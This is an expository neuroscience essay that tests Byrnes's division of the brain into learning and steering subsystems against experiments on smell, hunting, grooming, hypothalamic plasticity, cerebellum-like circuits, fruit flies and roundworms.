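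His view of how hard it would be to build a brain-like AI also depends on the anatomy. He thinks a working version might need only the brain's learning algorithm and a few inborn drives, perhaps curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and language. That would be far easier than copying the whole hypothalamus and brainstem. But if the cortex and striatum also contain many inborn circuits that intelligence depends on, engineers would have to identify and reproduce those too.

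## Innate circuits in the forebrain and learning in the brainstem

Byrnes's division rests on two anatomical claims that experiments can test. He holds that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain nothing useful to the animal until they have learned it, and that the hypothalamus and brainstem change with experience but don't learn from scratch. An apparent counterexample may fit his definition after all, or he may have to move a structure from one subsystem to the other. The division would be hard to defend if many structures used the same neurons for both learning and steering.

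### Unlearned responses to smell

Byrnes puts the whole amygdala in the Learning Subsystem, treating its pallial part as cortex and the rest as striatum. This fits the basolateral amygdala well. James, Ahamed and colleagues argue in *The proto-cortical amygdala* (2026) that it functions as an early form of neocortex. It resembles the deeper cortical layers and has dense two-way connections with the prefrontal cortex. Humans, macaques, mice and chickens share one type of its excitatory neurons. Much of the behaviour that James, Ahamed and colleagues link to the basolateral amygdala is learned, especially the recognition of threats.

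The cortical amygdala, a layered region at the brain's surface, is harder to classify. It belongs to the pallium, and about 80 percent of the neurons in its most studied part are excitatory. It receives input from the olfactory bulb, where signals from each type of odour receptor converge on their own small clusters, called glomeruli. Fibres from one glomerulus spread diffusely over the piriform cortex, the main olfactory area, but reach much the same places in the cortical amygdala of every mouse. *Cyto- and Myelo-Architecture of the Amygdaloid Complex of the Common Marmoset Monkey* cites similarly ordered connections in primates. This arrangement could let genes link a particular smell to a particular response in advance, which Byrnes thinks is impossible in the cortex.

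Root, Denny and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, tested whether innate responses to odours in mice depend on the route from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala. They put each mouse in a four-quadrant chamber, released an odour into one quadrant and scored the mouse's response with an index. A score of 0 meant that the mouse spent a quarter of its time in that quadrant, as expected by chance, and −100 meant that it stayed away completely. Mice avoided a chemical found in fox secretions and approached a component of rose oil. The researchers then used light to silence either the fibres from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala or the cortical amygdala's own neurons.

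| What the light silenced | Odour | Number of mice | Index without light | Index with light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the cortical amygdala | Fox | 11 | −65 | −8 |
| Input to the cortical amygdala | Rose | 6 | +48 | −8 |
| Neurons of the cortical amygdala | Fox | 5 | −70 | −15 |

Avoidance and attraction returned when the experimenters switched off the light that silenced the input fibres. Silencing the input to the piriform cortex did not stop either behaviour, although the light may have reached too little of that large region.

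Root and colleagues also marked the neurons that responded to an odour and later activated them with light alone. Mice avoided the quadrant where the light switched on their fox-odour neurons (an index of −49) and preferred the one where it switched on their rose-odour neurons (+42). Only about 4 percent of the marked rose-odour neurons also responded to the fox odour. This experiment alone doesn't rule out learning, because the mice smelled the odour during the marking and could have formed an association then.

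*Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits* reports a stricter test, in which researchers chose neurons by position instead of by odour. Stimulating the front of the cortical amygdala made mice stay away, and stimulating the rear attracted them. Neurons at the front project mainly to the medial amygdala, and neurons at the rear mainly to the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Silencing the neurons that project to the accumbens removed the mice's attraction to the rose odour, but they still avoided the fox odour. Silencing those that project to the medial amygdala weakened the avoidance and left the attraction intact.

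When the same researchers recorded from 345 of the region's neurons in 13 mice while presenting six odours, however, they found that the neurons' activity identified the odour but not whether mice like it. This suggests that the region doesn't simply contain "good" and "bad" neurons. An earlier study by Giuliano Iurilli and Sandeep Robert Datta, discussed in *Labeled as Innate, but Not Innately Labeled* (2017), had a similar result. A mouse's behaviour seems to depend on where the signals go next.

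Previous experience can't easily explain these responses, because even a baby mouse that has never met a fox runs from the smell of one, according to the Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior*. When Root and colleagues silenced the amygdala, the avoidance almost disappeared. If an inborn circuit elsewhere produced the avoidance and the amygdala only learned from it, that circuit should have kept working. These experiments are strong evidence that at least one part of the pallium is useful before it has learned anything.

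### Byrnes's answer on smell

Byrnes discusses the problem in *I’m confused about innate smell neuroanatomy*, which he last updated in August 2024. His theory led him to expect a route from the nose to the hypothalamus or brainstem that bypasses both the amygdala and the cortex. In fish, some olfactory neurons connect directly to the preoptic area of the hypothalamus, but nobody has identified the same pathway in mammals. Byrnes found a 2018 study reporting direct fibres from the olfactory bulb to the hypothalamus in rats, and gave it even odds of being right. He later found a 2012 report of such fibres. He also learned of the "necklace glomeruli", which seem to process predator odours and pheromones and connect to a region near the septum that he counts as part of the Steering Subsystem.

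These pathways may all exist in mammals, but they don't explain the results from the cortical amygdala. Shining light on the amygdala should have left any direct route to the hypothalamus working, yet the mice no longer avoided the fox odour.

Byrnes also estimated a 60 percent chance that he would move the medial amygdala to the Steering Subsystem after more reading. That would help explain avoidance, which depends on the medial amygdala, but he would have to move the cortical amygdala too, because the signals pass through it first. Attraction would still depend on the nucleus accumbens, which he assigns to the Learning Subsystem.

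He also suggests that the medial amygdala starts out as a relay, passing each input to a matching output until experience changes the connections. The region could then run a learning algorithm and still produce inborn responses. But a relay that keeps a mouse away from foxes is useful from the start, so it doesn't learn from scratch as Byrnes defines the term.

The simplest correction is to move the cortical amygdala from the learning subsystem to the steering subsystem. It is a small region, and Byrnes has said that minor exceptions wouldn't surprise him. But the region may also take part in learned responses to odours. Root and colleagues leave that possibility open, and *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* describes it as likely. If the same neurons support both innate and learned responses, the region doesn't belong wholly to either subsystem.

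### Pursuit of prey

In 2017 Wenfei Han, Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice hunt when experimenters activate the central amygdala, the part of the amygdala that resembles the striatum. According to the John B. Pierce Laboratory, where de Araujo worked, the mice chased prey they had never seen before and bit everything in their path, including sticks and bottle caps. Pursuit depended on fibres from the central amygdala to the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain, while biting depended on fibres to the reticular formation, which controls the muscles of the neck and jaw. Damage to either pathway impaired the behaviour that depended on it and left the other intact.

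Hunting is innate in mice. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* notes that stimulating the central amygdala, the striatal part of the amygdala, triggered hunting only when prey or something like prey was present. This suggests that the central amygdala strengthens the response to prey and doesn't issue the whole inborn sequence of movements. The sequence may come from the midbrain, since *Periaqueductal gray neurons encode the sequential motor program in hunting behavior* reports that neurons there represent the successive steps of a hunt. In young zebrafish, stimulating a single neuron in the pretectum, just in front of the midbrain, can start a hunting sequence with no prey in sight.

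The mouse experiments therefore fit Byrnes's definition. An inborn programme in the midbrain could produce the hunt, and the central amygdala could learn when to trigger it. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* also raises the question of how the same pathway from the central amygdala to the periaqueductal grey can trigger both pursuit and defence. A better test of Byrnes's claim would be to silence the central amygdala before a mouse's first encounter with prey. If the mouse then failed to hunt but was otherwise healthy, the central amygdala would probably contain something useful before any learning.

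### Grooming and the striatum

When a rat grooms its face, it often goes through a fixed sequence of up to about 25 movements. The rat begins with several fast, tight strokes around the nose, continues with small strokes of one paw and large strokes of both, and ends by licking its body. This order occurs thousands of times more often than it would if the rat made the same movements in random order.

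In 1996 Howard Cromwell and Kent Berridge made small lesions in different parts of the striatum and pallidum of rats to find out which part the grooming sequence depends on. The crucial site was in the front, upper and outer part of the striatum and measured 1.3 by 1 by 1 millimetres. Rats with damage there could still make every grooming movement, but they often failed to complete the sequence. Damage to the pallidum impaired the movements but left their order intact.

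Grooming seems to be unlearned. In the early 1970s John Fentress amputated the forelimbs of newborn mice and found that they still developed coordinated grooming movements of the shoulders and stumps. The mice closed their eyes and licked at the right moments even though no paw touched the face, so they can't have learned this by trial and error with a paw.

However, the striatum need not contain the sequence. Berridge had earlier cut through rats' brains at several levels and found that the brainstem can generate the basic pattern without the striatum, though less reliably. Rats also groom for weeks as pups, which gives the striatum time to learn from a pattern the brainstem already produces. On this reading, the striatum makes an inborn sequence more reliable, which Byrnes's definition allows.

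An unlearned contribution from the striatum would matter more than one from the cortical amygdala because the site, though tiny, lies in the main body of the striatum, and Byrnes suspects that the whole striatum runs a similar learning algorithm. To find out whether the contribution is learned, researchers would have to disable the site in very young rats and see whether their first grooming sequences were less complete.

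Organised activity in the cortex of newborn mammals is a further test of the claim that the learning parts start without useful content.

### Changes in the hypothalamus

Neurons in the hypothalamus can change with experience, and *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* cites the effect of winning fights as an example. In the experiment that showed this effect, published in 2020, Stefanos Stagkourakis, David Anderson and colleagues let male mice win fights on several days. Most of the mice became more aggressive, and a connection from a region beside the amygdala to their ventromedial hypothalamus grew stronger. Neither change occurred in the remaining mice, about a quarter of the males. Artificially strengthening the connection increased the effect of the training, and weakening it reduced the effect.

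This is good evidence that the hypothalamus stores something about the animal's past. Byrnes's definition allows this, because the circuit for aggression already works.

An experiment on mice that lost fights is harder for him to explain. In 2024 Takuya Osakada, Dayu Lin and colleagues reported that a mouse avoids the winner for weeks after a single defeat. The avoidance depends on oxytocin-responsive neurons in the front of the ventromedial hypothalamus. Before the fight, these neurons barely reacted to cues from the other mouse. During the defeat they became highly active, and afterwards the winner's cues alone were enough to excite them.

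The neurons have acquired a response to a stimulus that previously had little effect on them, which a tally of defeats wouldn't produce. They behave rather like Byrnes's Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in the striatum. Whether they fit his division of the brain depends largely on where in its brain the mouse recognises the winner. If the amygdala or cortex does this and sends the hypothalamus one signal for "this opponent", the hypothalamus might need to change only a few connections. But if the hypothalamic neurons can learn to respond to any of many incoming signals, they come close to learning from scratch, and Byrnes would have to move this cell group to the Learning Subsystem.

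Activity in the hypothalamus and midbrain can also drive learning, as Byrnes's theory requires. *Olfactory instruction for fear* (Canteras, Pavesi and Carobrez, 2015) reviews experiments on two areas involved in the innate fear of cat odour, the dorsal premammillary nucleus of the hypothalamus and part of the periaqueductal grey. Chemically stimulating either area can replace the painful or frightening event that experimenters normally use to teach a rat to fear a smell. The experiments don't rule out that learning also happens within these two areas.

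### Maps in the midbrain

Byrnes thinks the superior colliculus answers a limited set of built-in questions. One example he gives in *Neuroscience things that confuse me right now* is whether something in view looks like a spider.

Experiments on barn owls suggest that aligning the maps of sight and sound takes many more than the eight or so settings he guessed. Eric Knudsen and colleagues raised young owls with prisms over their eyes that shifted their view about 23 degrees to one side. Over several weeks, the map of sound in the owl's optic tectum moved to match. Most of the change happened in a neighbouring part of the midbrain that sends the tectum information about sound. In 2002 Peter Hyde and Knudsen destroyed a small part of the tectum and found that only the matching part of the sound map stopped adjusting. Parts of the map can therefore change separately, so a few settings for the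 whole map wouldn't be enough.

Byrnes had acknowledged that the system might be more complicated than he guessed. The owl's map still doesn't learn from scratch, because genes specify much of its layout. Even owls raised blind develop a map of sound, although it is often distorted. But the map has many adjustable connections and also works in a rough form from the beginning, so the number of such connections isn't a reliable way to tell the subsystems apart.

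### Conditioning in the hindbrain and spinal cord

An animal's reflexes can change without a forebrain. Rabbits learn to blink at a tone that regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye, and they can keep the learned response after surgeons disconnect the forebrain. This learning depends on the cerebellum, which Byrnes counts as a learning structure, so it isn't evidence against his view.

One result supports him directly. Grill and Norgren disconnected the forebrains of rats and gave them sugar solution followed by a drug that made them ill. Intact rats given the same treatment learned to reject the sugar, but the operated rats kept swallowing it after repeated pairings. The brainstem could judge the taste but couldn't learn from the illness. However, the experiment tested only one kind of learning, and the operation also cut off the hypothalamus.

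The spinal cord can learn a simple task without the brain. In 1998 James Grau and colleagues cut the spinal cords of rats at the upper back, so that the brain could no longer control the hind legs. One group received a shock whenever a hind leg was extended. Each rat in a second group received shocks at the same times as a partner in the first group, whatever the position of its own leg. Within half an hour, only the rats in the first group were holding the leg up. The second group later had difficulty learning the task even when the shocks depended on leg position. In 2024 Simon Lavaud, Aya Takeoka and colleagues found that mice need one class of inhibitory neurons in the spinal cord to learn a similar task and another to recall it.

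Shocks alone can't explain the difference between the groups in Grau's experiment, so the spinal cord did learn. This still fits Byrnes's definition, because the circuits that lift a leg away from something painful work before training, and the spinal cord only has to learn which position to keep the leg in.

The strongest evidence against his claim about the brainstem comes from the dorsal cochlear nucleus, a hearing centre in the hindbrain. Its upper layer is built like the cerebellum. Many small granule cells combine signals about sounds, movements and touch, and pass them along long parallel fibres to larger neurons, through connections that change in strength with experience. In 2017 Shobhit Singla, Nathaniel Sawtell and colleagues recorded from this nucleus while mice licked. The neurons responded to outside sounds but largely ignored the sound of the mouse's own licking. When the researchers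 repeatedly played a new sound in time with the licks, the responses to it gradually weakened. Fish have similar circuits in the hindbrain, and electric fish use one to cancel the effects of their own electrical discharges.

If Byrnes's argument about granule cells is right for the cerebellum, it should also hold for this circuit, which would then have to learn from scratch. The nucleus as a whole is still useful at first because it also receives signals directly from the ear. The boundary between learning and steering would run through the nucleus, with its cerebellum-like layer on the learning side. This is a modest change to Byrnes's division of the brain, since he could group all such circuits with the cerebellum, but it contradicts the claim that nothing in the brainstem learns from scratch.

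### Two pathways for smell in flies

The division is clearer in fruit flies. Their smell signals go to the mushroom body, where flies form memories of odours, and to the lateral horn, which produces many of their unlearned responses. *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body* describes how incoming fibres reach the Kenyon cells, whose long parallel fibres connect to a much smaller set of output neurons. Each Kenyon cell combines about seven inputs, selected largely at random, so the same cell doesn't represent the same smell in every fly. In the lateral horn, by contrast, incoming fibres branch in much the same places from one fly to the next.

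Some output neurons of the mushroom body connect to the lateral horn, and flies need certain lateral horn neurons to act on a memory. Byrnes's model predicts this kind of connection, because learned predictions have to reach inborn responses.

Innate values also affect what the mushroom body learns. *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* reports recordings from more than 500 flies as they learned to associate odours with rewards or punishments. Dopamine neurons that teach the mushroom body encoded both the innate and the learned value of a stimulus, and these signals controlled how memories were stored and erased. This agrees with the idea that inborn evaluations train a learning system, although, as in songbirds, the teaching signals are not purely inborn.

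Flies innately avoid carbon dioxide. In 2013, Lasse Bräcker, Ilona Grunwald Kadow and colleagues found that hungry flies need the mushroom body to do so, but well-fed flies don't. The mushroom body therefore seems to contribute to an innate response without special training. This raises the same difficulty as the cortical amygdala, though the case is weaker because the flies might have learned something about the gas earlier in life.

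### Mushroom body and cortex

Byrnes suspects that mushroom bodies and the cortex evolved from one structure in the common ancestor of insects and vertebrates. In *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies*, he compares mushroom bodies most closely with a part of the cortex that includes the amygdala, hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex. He adds that he doesn't know enough to have strong expectations, and that a lot can change in 700 million years.

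The best evidence for a common origin comes from gene activity. In 2010 Raju Tomer, Detlev Arendt and colleagues compared the developing mushroom bodies of the annelid worm *Platynereis* with the developing pallium of vertebrates. Both had similar combinations of active genes in a similar arrangement, and the researchers concluded that the two structures descend from the same ancestral tissue.

But the lineages in between are a problem for this conclusion. Acorn worms have no telencephalon and, according to Cisek, neither does amphioxus. If the common ancestor had a learning centre, both lineages must have lost it or reduced it beyond recognition. Alternatively, the shared genes might have marked out the front of a much simpler nervous system, from which insects and vertebrates later evolved learning centres independently.

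Similarities in function can't settle whether the mushroom body and the learning parts of the mammalian brain share an origin. *Learning on the fly*, from the University of Sussex, describes a computer model in which the mushroom body's dopamine neurons signal prediction errors, as dopamine neurons do in mammals, but such a useful method of learning could have evolved twice. The random mixing of signals isn't clear evidence of a shared origin either, since Byrnes says the cerebellum has it too.

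The learning centres more likely evolved separately, perhaps from related types of cell. That would strengthen Byrnes's general argument, because if insects and vertebrates independently evolved one pathway for learned responses to smell and another for innate ones, the arrangement probably has advantages.

### The roundworm *C. elegans*

The nematode study that Byrnes cites used *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons in its most common form. Untrained worms are attracted to the smell of certain harmful bacteria, but lose this attraction after the bacteria have made them ill. In 2010 Heon-ick Ha, Yun Zhang and colleagues destroyed individual neurons with a laser and found that the worms needed one circuit for the untrained preference and another for the learned one.

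Byrnes thinks this counts against the view that experience adjusts the inborn settings of a single pathway, but he doesn't know to what extent the worm's learning pathway starts from scratch.

His caution is justified. The worm's learning circuit consists of a small number of identifiable neurons, connected in much the same way in every animal, and training changes how strongly signals pass through it. By Byrnes's own criteria, this looks more like a hardwired circuit with a few adjustable settings than a system that learns from scratch. The worm's separate circuits for innate and learned preferences are therefore not enough to show that it has a Learning Subsystem.
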